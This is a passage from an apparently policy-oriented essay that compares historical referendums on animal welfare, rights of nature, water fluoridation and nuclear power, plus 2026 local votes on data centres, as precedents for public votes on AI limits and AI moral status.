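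In 1893, Swiss voters approved a ban on slaughtering animals without stunning them first, with about 60% of the vote. It was the first federal initiative to pass. The measure was formally about cruelty, but it outlawed kosher slaughter, and antisemitism drove much of the campaign.

In 2018, Proposition 12 set minimum floor areas, such as 24 square feet for a breeding pig, and required cage-free housing for hens after 2021. Proposition 2 had not specified floor areas or banned cages outright. Proposition 12 also banned the sale of eggs, pork and veal from other states that didn't meet its standards, as CBS News' *Proposition 12, Farm Animal Space Minimum, Passes* (2018) explains. About 63% voted for it, as with Proposition 2. Some animal protection groups opposed it because they thought it was too weak.

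The sales ban raises the problem of outsiders without a vote, in this case farmers. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, and a pig farmer in Iowa had no say in the rules. Missouri and other states had sued over an earlier California law on imported eggs, but the courts held that they had no standing to sue (Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 2 (2008)*). In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld Proposition 12 by five votes to four against a challenge from pork producers.

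### Voting and shopping

Before 2008, less than a tenth of the eggs sold in the United States were cage-free, although most supermarkets carried them. Many Californians must therefore have voted against the kind of eggs they bought. Agricultural economists call this the vote-buy gap, and they disagree about whether the vote or the purchase shows what people really want.

Someone could reasonably decline to buy cage-free eggs and still vote for a law requiring them. Suppose the eggs cost $1 more per dozen and a person eats 25 dozen a year, which is about what one hen lays. Buying them costs that person $25 a year and improves the life of one hen. A law costs the same person the same $25 but improves the lives of tens of millions of hens, because everybody else pays too.

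Caplan's point that a vote costs the voter almost nothing suggests a less flattering explanation. Voters can feel humane for free, while shoppers have to pay more for the more expensive box. On this account, purchases are better evidence than votes of what people value.

California provides a rough test of these two explanations. The economists Conner Mullally and Jayson Lusk estimated in 2018 that the new hen rules had raised egg prices in the state by about 22% on average over their first 20 months or so, before the effect fell to about 9%. If voters had supported Proposition 2 only because it seemed free, support for a stricter version should have dropped once they had paid, but it barely changed. The test is imperfect because bird flu also raised egg prices in 2015 and many shoppers may never have connected the price with their vote.

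The Swiss result suggests the opposite. The "no" campaign concentrated on prices, and a large share of voters who disliked intensive farms voted to keep them. After the defeat, VIER PFOTEN asked people to make the right choice when shopping, which means voluntarily paying higher prices while others don't.

Rules on the treatment of AI systems would burden voters to very different degrees. Most people would lose nothing under a ban on gratuitous cruelty to chatbots. A rule that stopped companies from running or deleting useful systems at will would affect services that many voters use every day, so it might do about as well at the polls as the ban on animal experiments.

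### Rights for nature

Voters in Ecuador have also approved rights for something that isn't human. In September 2008, about 64% of them approved a constitution that gives nature, or Pacha Mama, the right to exist and to maintain and regenerate its life cycles. Any person or community can ask the authorities to enforce these rights, so nature doesn't need an appointed lawyer.

But that vote shows little about what Ecuadorians thought of the idea. An elected assembly had written the constitution's 444 articles, and voters had to accept or reject them all together. Many were mainly voting for or against President Rafael Correa. Similarly, Switzerland's constitution has recognised the dignity of living creatures since 1992, when about 74% of voters approved an article on reproductive medicine and genetic engineering that contained the phrase. Hardly anyone is likely to have based their vote on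 that phrase.

Judges then determined most of what Ecuador's clause means in practice. In 2021 the Constitutional Court stopped mining in the Los Cedros cloud forest. In January 2022, in a case about a woolly monkey called Estrellita, it held that individual wild animals can hold rights under the clause. This ruling came about two weeks before Basel's voters refused to grant such rights, and it relied on a text that a large majority of Ecuador's voters had approved without debating monkeys. Supporters of animal rights might conclude that they should put their proposal in a long document, where it would attract little attention. Opponents could reasonably say that nobody in Ecuador consented to rights for monkeys.

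Toledo, Ohio, held a vote solely on rights for nature. In August 2014 toxic algae in Lake Erie, fed largely by fertiliser and manure from farms, made the tap water of about half a million people undrinkable for nearly three days. Residents who thought the state was doing too little proposed the Lake Erie Bill of Rights, an amendment to the city's charter. It gave the lake the right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve" and allowed any resident to sue on its behalf. In February 2019 about 61% of those who voted supported it, but turnout was only about 9%, so roughly one registered voter in twenty voted for it.

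A farm business sued the next day. A year later a federal judge, Jack Zouhary, struck the measure down, mainly because it was too vague. Under the Fourteenth Amendment a law must be clear about what it forbids, and no farmer could work out what would stop a lake from flourishing. Fishing, planting corn and driving a petrol car might all have broken it. He also held that the city had exceeded its powers, since the measure would have overridden Ohio law and governed a lake that borders four states and two countries. He added that Toledo could probably pass a valid law against pollution if it drafted one carefully, and gave the example of a limit on phosphorus fertiliser in Madison, Wisconsin.

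Ecuador's clause is no more precise than Toledo's. It survived because it is in a national constitution, so there was no higher domestic law for it to violate, and because a court was willing to work out its meaning case by case. Toledo's measure had neither advantage. Ohio's legislature had also passed a provision in 2019 to prevent anyone from suing on behalf of nature, so the measure would have faced legal obstacles even without the federal ruling.

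The judge's objection would apply to many possible ballot measures on AI. If a measure gave AI systems a right to "flourish", developers would not know whether retraining a model or switching off an old one was illegal. California's requirement of 24 square feet for a pig was clear, although no one could infer a pig's moral status from that number.

### Britain's review of animal sentience

British law took another route to protecting octopuses, crabs and lobsters. In 2021 the government introduced a bill requiring ministers to consider the welfare of sentient animals, meaning those that can feel. The bill at first covered only vertebrates, and the government asked a team led by Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, whether cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) and decapods (crabs, lobsters, shrimps and their relatives) could feel too.

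The team reviewed more than 300 scientific studies against eight criteria:

- The animal has nociceptors, which are nerve cells that detect harmful stimuli.
- It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
- Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions.
- Painkillers or anaesthetics change how it responds to harm.
- It weighs a threat against a possible reward.
- It protects itself flexibly, for example by tending a wound.
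- It learns to associate events with harm or reward, beyond merely getting used to them.
- When injured, it will seek out or work for pain relief.

The researchers judged the evidence very strong if an animal met seven or eight criteria with high confidence, and strong if it met five or six. The evidence was very strong for octopuses and strong for true crabs, but much thinner for some shrimps, mainly because few scientists had studied them. The team still recommended protecting all cephalopods and decapods, and the government amended the bill in November 2021.

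The recommendation combined a factual finding with a value judgement about how much evidence is enough. Someone who required stronger evidence could have included octopuses and left out shrimps. But the report presented the two separately, so members of parliament could see how strong the evidence was before deciding what to do, whereas a ballot paper has no room for eight criteria and a confidence level for each.

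The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 passed without much public conflict, partly because it required little. It set up a committee that reports on whether ministers have given proper regard to animals' welfare, and ministers must reply to parliament. The Act did not ban boiling lobsters alive. Switzerland had restricted that practice in 2018 by government ordinance, without a popular vote or a formal declaration that lobsters have rights.

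The British Act passed easily and the Basel initiative lost heavily, although both were meant to bind mainly public authorities. The difference may come from their wording, since the initiative's "fundamental rights" invites a comparison with humans that the Act's "sentience" does not. The popular vote doesn't explain it well, because Basel's parliament had also rejected the initiative.

A similar review of AI systems would need different criteria. Three of the eight criteria concern nerves and brains, which AI systems don't have, and most of the others concern behaviour, which developers can train. In one experiment, injured octopuses came to prefer the chamber where they had received a local anaesthetic. This is persuasive evidence of pain because octopuses can't have learned the behaviour from written descriptions of animals in pain, whereas language models are trained on many such descriptions.

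## Votes on technical risk: fluoridation and nuclear power

Votes on fluoride in drinking water and on nuclear power are the closest precedents for a vote on limits to AI development. In both cases, most voters could not assess the evidence themselves, and the harm they worried about was either rare and catastrophic or slow to appear. Researchers have studied these votes for decades and can often compare them with decisions by councils or ministries on the same technology.

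### Fluoride in the water

In 1945 Grand Rapids, Michigan, became the first city to add fluoride to its water to prevent tooth decay. Most American dental and medical associations soon supported the practice, at about one part per million. Opponents disputed the benefit, warned of harms ranging from allergies to cancer, and objected that it medicated everyone without their consent. Many towns held popular votes on it. *The sociology of the fluoridation controversy* (Martin, 1989), a critical review of the research, reports that over several decades most of those votes went against fluoridation.

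The largest of the classic studies, by Robert Crain, Elihu Katz and Donald Rosenthal (1969), covered more than 700 cities. Cities were most likely to adopt fluoridation where party politicians were in charge and residents had few ways to intervene. Nonpartisan governments gave residents more influence and were more likely to hold a vote, so fewer of those cities adopted it. Crain and his colleagues concluded that broad popular participation "spells defeat to fluoridation".

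A simple comparison of votes with council decisions would exaggerate the effect of voting, because opponents demand a vote where they are already strong. Comparing forms of government avoids part of this problem, since most cities had chosen theirs before anyone proposed fluoride. But Crain and his colleagues found that the most educated communities had the most trouble with the issue, and nonpartisan cities were often middle-class, so some of the difference between forms of government may come from their residents. The procedure probably still mattered a lot. By the 1980s about 53% of Americans drank water with added fluoride, even though most popular votes had rejected it. New York and Chicago both adopted it without a popular vote.

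Social scientists at first tried to explain opposition to fluoridation by looking for faults in the opponents. An early study found that fewer of them had finished high school, but later work found support highest among the most and least educated. Another theory was that people who felt powerless voted no to retaliate against doctors and officials, but this fits poorly with the resistance in educated towns. Neither theory explains why early polls often showed large majorities for fluoridation in places that later rejected it.

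Harvey Sapolsky, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offered a better explanation in 1968. During a campaign, voters hear people with expert titles on both sides. They cannot tell that the American Dental Association carries more weight than an obscure body with a respectable name, so they vote "no" because it looks safer. Opponents therefore only need to create doubt. The American Dental Association (2025) still blames defeats on small, well-organised groups that confuse voters with frightening allegations.

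Martin objects that Sapolsky's theory doesn't explain why similar campaigns against pasteurised milk faded away. He also argues that a "no" vote can be a considered value judgement. Someone might accept that fluoride probably helps but refuse to impose even a small risk on everybody when children could take tablets instead. Sapolsky doubted that voters thought this way. When a newspaper columnist described the votes as a conflict over individual liberty, Sapolsky (1969) replied in a letter that people were more likely to be weighing their own advantages and disadvantages.

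European governments usually decided without a popular vote, and nearly all of them ended up without large-scale fluoridation too. A Danish minister explained that some questions about health and the environment had not been answered and hardly could be. Sapolsky attributed the same caution to confused voters, but the minister had expert advice. Some European countries also had an alternative in fluoridated salt, which people could choose to buy in shops.

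### How the evidence on fluoride changed

The science on fluoridation has changed, so it is too simple to describe these votes as science against ignorance. In 1977 researchers tested people who had signed a petition against fluoridation in Massachusetts on twelve statements. They marked respondents wrong for doubting that fluoridation could cut children's cavities by 50–60%, or for thinking that nobody had thoroughly tested its long-term effects, though both views look more reasonable today.

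In 2024 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, found that in studies up to 1975 fluoridation reduced the number of decayed, missing or filled baby teeth by about two per child. In later studies the reduction was about a quarter of a tooth, probably because most children now use fluoride toothpaste. The same year the US National Toxicology Program concluded, with moderate confidence, that children exposed to more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre of water tend to have lower IQs. American towns aim for 0.7 milligrams, and the programme had too little data to tell whether that level affects IQ. A federal judge then ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to respond to the risk.

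Much of the research on fluoride and IQ comes from parts of China and other countries where the water naturally contains a lot of fluoride. The sociologist John Robert Warren and his colleagues reported in 2025 that American teenagers who had grown up with fluoridated water did slightly better on school tests than those who hadn't. Fluoridation at the American dose probably still has a small benefit, and nobody has shown that it harms children's intelligence. But a town that votes against it out of caution gives up much less than it would have in 1960.

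Elected bodies haven't followed the evidence much more consistently than voters. The commissioners of Pinellas County, Florida, stopped fluoridation in 2011. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Battles over water fluoridation spread across the country* recounts that a newspaper urged voters the next year to replace two of them with supporters of fluoride, and voters did. The new board restored fluoridation. The city council of Calgary, Canada, also ended fluoridation in 2011. By 2019 about 65% of seven-year-olds there had decay in their baby teeth, compared with 55% in Edmonton, which had kept fluoride. In 2021, 62% of Calgary's voters supported bringing it back. In 2025 the legislatures of Utah and Florida banned fluoridation statewide.

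Portland, Oregon, is a better example of voters resisting expert advice. The city council voted 5–0 for fluoridation in September 2012, according to High Country News' *Don’t drink the water*, and opponents forced a referendum. In May 2013 about 60% voted against it, although supporters had raised three times as much money as opponents. *Score one for the antiscience cranks in Portland on fluoridation* (2013), a post on the blog Respectful Insolence, called this a victory for quackery. Portland's voters had approved fluoridation in 1978 but repealed it in 1980, before the city had added any fluoride.

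Better information might help. *Helpful Lessons from CWF Referenda*, published by the pro-fluoridation campaign I Like My Teeth, describes a study of more than 900 precincts in three large American cities. An increase of one standard deviation in health literacy predicted 12 percentage points more support for fluoridation. But precincts with high health literacy probably differ in other ways too, including income, so teaching people about health might not have such a large effect.

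### Austria's unused reactor

Austria started building its first nuclear power station in 1972 at Zwentendorf, on the Danube upstream from Vienna, and it was ready to run by 1978. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky's Social Democrats had a majority in parliament and could have approved it alone, but they wanted the conservative People's Party to share the responsibility. The conservatives refused, although some of their leading politicians with business ties wanted the plant to open. According to Forum Politische Bildung's *Volksabstimmung Zwentendorf* (1998), an Austrian civic education text, their refusal revived the idea of a referendum, which opponents of nuclear power had proposed earlier. Polls showed that about 60% of Austrians supported starting the plant, so the government expected to win.

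On 5 November 1978, 1,576,709 people voted to start the plant and 1,606,777 voted against, or 49.5% to 50.5%. Turnout was 64%. In the town of Zwentendorf, which had gained financially from the construction, only 56% voted in favour.

The ballot concerned a single law on the peaceful use of nuclear energy, whose title also named the Zwentendorf plant. Voters who accepted nuclear power in general but disliked a reactor close to Vienna could not express that view. The law specified no consequences if voters rejected it, and lawyers had pointed out before the vote that a "no" would not automatically prevent the plant from opening. Kreisky feared that the plant's owners would sue for an operating licence. Parliament therefore banned nuclear power in December, unanimously according to Naturschutzbund's *40 Jahre Zwentendorf*.

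Kreisky had made the vote partly about himself. Asked about a possible defeat, he said "I do not want to say that I will definitely not resign". According to *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant*, from the House of Austrian History, this made People's Party politicians campaign harder for a "no". Many Austrians still think his threat decided the result.

PLAGE's *„Kreisky-Effekt“ zugunsten des Nein*, by an anti-nuclear campaigner from Salzburg, disputes this with a 1980 poll of 1,500 people. In that poll, 52.5% would still have voted against the plant, and opponents who supported Kreisky's party were especially likely to stay at home to avoid defying it. The threat may therefore have kept as many opponents away as it attracted. But among people certain to vote, 51.4% favoured the plant. A slightly different turnout could have reversed the outcome in either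 year, so the referendum result is weak evidence of what most Austrians wanted.

Party loyalty showed in Vienna, where working-class Social Democratic districts mostly voted "yes" and middle-class districts voted "no". It mattered much less in Vorarlberg, in the far west, where residents had spent years worrying about a planned reactor just across the Swiss border. About 84% voted "no" there, although the Social Democrats had won over a third of the vote in 1975. Without Vorarlberg, Austria would have approved the plant by more than 50,000 votes.

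Kreisky stayed in office, and in 1979 his party won 51% of the vote, its best result ever. The plant's owners kept it in working order, hoping politicians would change the decision, and gave up in 1985. The total cost was 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion, according to *After the referendum*, on the power station's website. Austria's constitution now prohibits starting up a nuclear power station (hdgö's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*).

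Austrian utilities later built a coal-fired power station at nearby Dürnrohr, which used the transmission lines meant for Zwentendorf. By the usual estimates, coal kills several hundred times as many people as nuclear power per unit of electricity, mostly through air pollution, even counting deaths from Chernobyl. Voters who wanted to avoid the danger of nuclear power may therefore have ended up with a larger danger that the ballot paper didn't mention.

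### Sweden, Italy and Switzerland

Austria voted before any accident at a nuclear power station had caused worldwide alarm. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within days Sweden's Social Democrats, who had opposed a popular vote on nuclear power, agreed to hold one.

In March 1980 Swedish voters chose among three options that would all eventually end nuclear power, so anyone who wanted to keep it indefinitely had to vote for a phase-out or leave the ballot blank. Options 1 and 2 both let Sweden finish the reactors under construction, run at most twelve, and phase them out as the need for electricity allowed. Option 2 added public ownership and energy saving. Option 3 would have closed the six reactors already running within ten years and stopped the rest from opening. Option 1 received 18.9% of the vote, Option 2 received 39.1% and Option 3 received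 38.7%. The remaining ballots were blank.

The result was hard to interpret. Option 2 won the most votes, 58% chose one of the two slower options, and nearly everyone voted for some kind of phase-out. Parliament then set an end date of 2010, which had not been on the ballot. Party cues mattered, since each option had its own party sponsors, but they didn't fully determine how people voted. Option 3 drew more support than the parties behind it, which had won only about a quarter of the vote in the 1979 election.

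Sweden finished all twelve reactors. It closed the two at Barsebäck in 1999 and 2005, partly because of pressure from Denmark. They stood about 20 kilometres from Copenhagen, whose residents had no vote in 1980. In 2010 parliament dropped the phase-out and allowed new reactors to replace old ones, and the government now wants to build more.

In November 1987, eighteen months after the explosion at Chernobyl, Italy voted on whether to repeal three legal provisions on nuclear power. They covered the government's power to choose sites over local objections, payments to towns that accepted plants, and the state electricity company's involvement in reactors abroad. Between 72% and 81% of voters supported each repeal. The ballot did not include a question on closing the country's nuclear plants, but politicians interpreted the result as a rejection of nuclear power and shut the remaining plants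 by 1990.

In 2011, Italians had already gathered the signatures for a vote on Silvio Berlusconi's plan to build new reactors when a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. His government suspended the plan, and he said openly that this would give the public time to calm down. Judges let the vote go ahead anyway, three months after the accident. About 94% voted against the plan. Turnout was 55%, making this the first set of Italian referendums since 1995 to reach the quorum. A question on the same ballot, about a law that helped Berlusconi avoid his own trials, probably brought out his opponents. But about half of all eligible Italians voted against nuclear power, a much stronger result than the bare majority in Austria.

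Swiss voters have faced the question repeatedly, which makes it easier to see whether opinion followed accidents.

| Date | Proposal | Voters in favour | Latest major accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1979 | Require regional votes to approve new plants | 48.8% | None |
| September 1984 | Build no more plants | 45.0% | Three Mile Island, 5 years earlier |
| September 1990 | Build no new plants for ten years | 54.5% | Chernobyl, 4 years earlier |
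| September 1990 | Phase out nuclear power | 47.1% | Chernobyl, 4 years earlier |
| May 2003 | Extend the moratorium | 41.6% | Chernobyl, 17 years earlier |
| May 2003 | Phase out nuclear power | 33.7% | Chernobyl, 17 years earlier |
| November 2016 | Close each plant after 45 years | 45.8% | Fukushima, 5 years earlier |
| May 2017 | Energy law that included a ban on new plants | 58.2% | Fukushima, 6 years earlier |

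The wording varied, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. The 1979 initiative, for instance, would have required a majority of all eligible voters in the region to approve a plant. According to Swissvotes, a database of Swiss popular votes, the government objected that abstentions would count as votes against the plant, and even someone who disliked nuclear power might have agreed with that objection.

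The table still suggests that accidents matter and that their effect fades. Support for a phase-out was 47% four years after Chernobyl and 34% after seventeen years, and it recovered after Fukushima. But nearly half of voters had supported restrictions in February 1979, five weeks before Three Mile Island. Austria also rejected its reactor without an accident, so accidents alone don't explain opposition.

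### Accidents, wording and what lasted

An accident is evidence about how safe a technology is, so it can be reasonable for people to change their minds after one. How much they should change them depends on the cause. The Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design without the strong containment building that surrounds most Western reactors, so the accident was weaker evidence about Italy's plants than many Italians probably assumed.

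Legislatures reacted to accidents much as voters did. In 2010 the German parliament extended the working lives of the country's reactors. In June 2011, after Fukushima, it voted 513 to 79 to close them all by 2022. No referendum had forced this. Denmark's parliament had ruled out nuclear power in 1985, a year before Chernobyl, also without a referendum. A popular vote may even slow the reaction if citizens have to start the process. Swiss campaigners launched initiatives soon after Chernobyl and Fukushima, but voters didn't decide them until four and five years after the accidents. Italy voted three months after Fukushima because campaigners had already submitted the signatures.

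The wording of the ballot mattered at least as much as the timing. On the same day in 1990, Swiss voters approved a ten-year pause and rejected a phase-out. *Citizens as Legislators* treats the pause as an example of how initiatives can impose national policy, but voters approved only the milder of the two measures. A proposal to pause frontier AI development would probably also get more votes than a proposal to ban it.

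Which side needed a "yes" also mattered. In Austria the government needed a "yes" to start a reactor and narrowly lost. In Switzerland opponents usually needed a "yes" to restrict reactors, and they usually lost. If uncertain voters tend to choose "no", as Sapolsky thought, they make a technology less likely to be approved in a vote on permitting it and less likely to be limited in a vote on restricting it. A vote on whether to permit a more capable AI system might therefore go differently from a vote on whether to prohibit one, even with the same electorate and evidence.

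A large majority did not make a decision last longer. Austria's ban has survived since 1978 on a margin of about 30,000 votes. Italy's government approved a bill to allow new reactors in 2025, despite the 94% vote. Switzerland's government proposed lifting its ban the same year, in response to a new initiative, although its voters may get the final say. Austria had no working reactors, and once the company had sold off its equipment, there were no workers or owners to campaign for a reversal. Banning something before it starts is probably easier to sustain than phasing out something that many people already use. This would favour voting on AI early, when the evidence is weakest.

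### Voting without knowing the details

Few of the people who voted on Zwentendorf could have judged the quality of its welds, but they might not have needed to if they could rely on someone who was able to. The political scientist Arthur Lupia calls voters competent if they make the same choice they would have made with more information (Lupia (2004), in *The Democratic Dilemma*), so even a voter who knows almost nothing can be competent by his definition.

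Lupia tested the idea on a confusing ballot in California, where voters faced five rival initiatives about insurance and lawyers' fees in November 1988. The insurance industry sponsored Propositions 104 and 106, trial lawyers backed 100, a dissident insurer backed 101, and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader backed 103. The industry's $60 million campaign was the most expensive the state had seen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader’s Prop. 103*. Only Nader's measure passed, with 51.1% of the vote (Los Angeles Times' *Final Election Vote Returns*).

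*Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (Lupia, 1994) used an exit poll to test whether voters knew what each measure would do, such as introduce no-fault insurance or guarantee discounts for good drivers, and which measures the insurance industry supported. Each figure in the table is the gap in support for a measure, in percentage points, between badly informed voters and those who knew both the contents and the industry's position.

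| Measure | Badly informed, knew the industry's position | Badly informed, did not know it | Same comparison, stricter scoring: knew it | Stricter scoring: did not know it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 100 | 0.5 | 27.8 | 8.4 | 31.5 |
| Proposition 101 | 2.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Proposition 103 | 0.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 35.8 |
| Proposition 104 | 0.0 | 17.8 | 6.4 | 17.8 |
| Proposition 106 | 2.0 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 35.2 |

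Badly informed voters who knew where the insurers stood voted almost exactly like well-informed voters. Those who didn't know often voted very differently, with a gap of almost 50 percentage points on Nader's ballot measure. The close match was partly an artefact of the scoring, though. Lupia gave credit for boxes that people had correctly left blank, even if they had skipped them out of ignorance, so a person ticking answers at random had about an even chance of counting as well informed. Under the stricter scoring, which ignores blanks and subtracts marks for wrong answers, the gaps for voters who knew the insurers' position grow to between 3 and 8 percentage points, but they remain much smaller than the gaps for those who didn't.

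The survey also set a low bar for being well informed, since it tested only whether people knew what the measures said, not whether they knew how the measures would affect premiums. People who knew the industry's position may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their votes, such as how much they cared about insurance.

Lupia and Mathew McCubbins later worked out when such shortcuts should help. In their model, a voter chooses between two options, and an adviser who may know more, but may also lie, says which is better. The voter should follow the advice only if the adviser might know something useful and is more likely than not to share her interests. Suppose the adviser knows the answer, tells the truth if their interests match and lies if they conflict. If the chance of a match is 80%, following the advice is right 80% of the time. At 50%, it is no better than tossing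 a coin. If the voter believes the chance is 80% but it is really 30%, she will be wrong 70% of the time when she follows the advice.

They tested this in a laboratory by paying people a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. Another participant advised them, and a hidden die roll determined that adviser's knowledge and interests. Advice helped when advisers faced a large enough penalty for lying, or when there was a good chance that a false statement would be replaced with the true answer. Without such conditions or a good reason to trust the adviser, advice generally didn't help.

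The insurance vote met similar conditions, even though drivers had no reason to trust the insurers' advice. Drivers knew what the insurers wanted, and the $60 million the insurers spent showed how much they wanted it. A driver who wanted lower premiums could vote the other way. The insurers seem to have understood this, because they also paid for campaign groups that looked like consumer organisations. In his doctoral thesis, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes*, Lupia (1991) had already warned that without credible cues rational voters can choose the outcome they like least, which would let rich groups manipulate the result.

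Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins found less benefit from shortcuts in a later study, *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*. In November 2008 they interviewed 1,002 voters leaving polling places in San Diego about Proposition 7, which would have required utilities to get half their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. They asked voters whether they wanted much more renewable energy even at higher prices and, several minutes later, how they had voted. Only 2.4% could answer all three factual questions about the measure and its opponents.

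About 26% had voted against their own stated preference. Of those who favoured renewable energy, 36% voted "no", while 12.5% of those who didn't favour it voted "yes". Neither knowing the facts nor knowing that the utilities opposed the measure made a measurable difference. Burnett and colleagues suggest that many people vote "no" as a defence against complicated proposals, much as Sapolsky said about fluoride. But several environmental groups also opposed Proposition 7 because they thought it was badly drafted, so some supporters of renewable energy probably had good reasons to vote "no".

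Research on voters' competence is, on the whole, fairly favourable. The *Democracy Reform Primer Series*, which summarises studies of American political reforms, concludes that most evidence does not support the fear that voters lack the competence for important public decisions. EVIC's *Can voters make decisions on initiatives* reports that few Californians answered "don't know" when pollsters asked about 34 initiatives between 2000 and 2012. This is weaker evidence of competence, since people often have opinions on things they know little about.

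Shortcuts work worst when opponents can imitate a credible source, as in the fluoridation campaigns, or when a source's motives are unclear. A vote on frontier AI might have both problems. Everyone knew that insurers wanted to keep their profits, but people already dispute Anthropic's motives for supporting regulation, so voters can learn much less from an AI company's position. A cautious voter might do better to look for a source that takes a position against its own interest, such as a company that accepts a limit that would hurt its business more than its rivals'.

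The model's implications are bleaker for votes on the moral status of AI systems. Advice can improve a choice only if the adviser knows something that the voter doesn't. Experts can explain how an AI system works and which theories of consciousness would apply to it, but nobody yet knows whether it feels anything, so even an honest adviser with no conflict of interest could not tell voters.

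## Local votes on data centres in 2026

Data centres house computer servers, and the largest new ones are for training and running AI models. In 2026 dozens of American towns held popular votes on whether to allow or restrict them. These votes are the closest thing so far to popular votes on limiting AI, although they were about buildings and not about what AI models may do.

### The results

On 3 November, the day of the midterm elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres. The side that wanted limits won 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), a tally for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia.

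| Kind of measure | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | All approved |
| Partial ban | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | All approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | All approved |
| Zoning rules | 2 | Ohio | Both approved |
| Voter approval for large developments | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin | Both approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers who want tax breaks | 1 | Ohio | Approved |
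| Advisory question opposing data centres | 2 | Illinois | Both approved |
| Stricter review of large developments | 1 | North Dakota | Rejected |
| Advisory question supporting data centres | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | All rejected |
| Rezoning of land for data centres | 4 | Ohio | All rejected |
| Data centres as a permitted use of one site | 1 | Nevada | Rejected |
| Terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Ohio | Rejected |

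Six earlier votes in 2026 had gone the same way. The first was in April in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where a $15 billion data centre campus for the software company Oracle is under construction. Residents voted 2,710 to 1,371 for an initiative that requires the city to get voters' approval before creating any tax incremental district costing more than $10 million (Ballotpedia, *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*). These districts use the extra property tax from new development to pay for roads and pipes. The vote restricted future data centres, so it did not stop the Oracle campus that had prompted it (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*).

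The side that wanted limits has won 46 of 49 votes this year, including Clarksville, Arkansas's two measures, which it lost on 1 December. Voters there approved up to $55 billion in industrial revenue bonds for a data centre, as Platt (2026) reported in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*. The city council had authorised the bonds in July, and residents forced a referendum with 425 signatures on each of two ordinances. The vote concerned financing, not whether the company, Serverfarm, could build, according to McCauley (2026) in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*. Construction had already begun, and the Mountain Home Observer, an Arkansas news site, described local opposition as muted.

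Two more votes are due this month. On 8 December, Hollis, Maine, votes on a 180-day moratorium. Mandan, North Dakota, votes on 15 December on whether to ban data centres that would together use 25 megawatts or more. More than 700 residents signed the Mandan petition after Stark Power proposed a $3.4 billion project, according to Bismarck Source's *Mandan Voters Decide on Proposed Data Center Ban* (2026).

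The exception on 3 November was Harwood, a small town in North Dakota, where 325 people voted against an initiative and 105 voted for it. Greenwood (2026) explains in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the initiative would have required an independent technical review, at least one public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project. It would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data centre for which the council had already rezoned 320 acres in 2025. The mayor opposed the initiative and objected to people describing the result as a simple vote on data centres. The initiative's supporters blame its defeat on the campaign against it (Minot Daily News, *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*, 2026). A vote against these extra requirements is weak evidence that Harwood wants more data centres.

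### Yes to limits, no to permissions

Voters approved 27 of the 28 measures that would have restricted or opposed data centres, and rejected all 13 that favoured them. They evidently understood which answer meant fewer data centres and chose it. Sapolsky thought that confused voters choose "no" because it looks safer, but that habit would have defeated the restrictions too. A habit of voting "yes", or a trick in the wording, cannot explain the results either.

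A smaller habit of voting "no" could still have affected the margins. Suppose 70% of a town opposes data centres, and one voter in ten votes "no" on everything. A restriction would then pass with 63%, and a permission would fail with 73% against. The actual results loosely fit this pattern. Restrictions won 62.8% in Janesville, Wisconsin, and 66% in Port Washington. Opposition was higher on advisory questions that asked for support. Miller (2026), in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*, collected results from Illinois, where nearly 80% voted against in Joliet and at least 74% in four townships near St. Louis. But these are different towns, and people may vote more freely when the result isn't binding, so the gap may have nothing to do with a "no" habit.

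The votes also don't show whether people dislike data centres or dislike change, because a ban and a refused rezoning both leave a town looking as it did before. Dislike of change could explain the Clarksville result, since the data centre there was already going up, but Port Washington's voters approved limits while a huge campus was under construction.

The 41 results are also not independent tests of opinion. Ohio held 21 of the votes, four of them in the town of Wilmington, and many Ohio petitions had a common source. Campaigners had proposed a state constitutional amendment to ban data centres above 25 megawatts. It needed 413,487 signatures by 1 July and didn't reach the November ballot, but a group called ConserveOhio adapted its language for individual towns, according to *Local politics the small time data center resistance* in the Columbus outlet Matter News. A statewide vote would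 have been a much better measure of what Ohioans in general think.

Town petitions need far fewer signatures. In Heath, Ohio, 220 would have been enough, according to The Reporting Project's *Heath rejects petitions to put a data center ban*. A few dozen people willing to knock on doors could therefore bring about a vote, usually in a town where a developer had already arrived. As a result, the votes mostly leave out places that welcome data centres or have never thought about them. Still, petitions signed by a few hundred people almost never lost at the ballot, so opposition in these towns was much wider than the group that organised it.

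The November measures were on the same ballot as the midterm elections, so low turnout is not a good explanation for the results. The electorate was much broader than in Toledo's vote on the rights of Lake Erie, which had 9% turnout. In Harwood, which has about 800 residents, 430 people voted on the measure.

### What the voters were deciding

Very little of the argument was about AI. In Trenton, Ohio, residents campaigned against a planned 250-megawatt data centre near homes, a school and a park. In WYSU's *Trenton residents seek to put data center ban on November ballot* (2026), Barry Blankenship, who lives half a mile away, said he wanted a ban "because of its location, not about what it is". Other residents worried about noise, water and electricity bills. Someone could hold all these views and still welcome more capable AI, as long as the data centres were built elsewhere.

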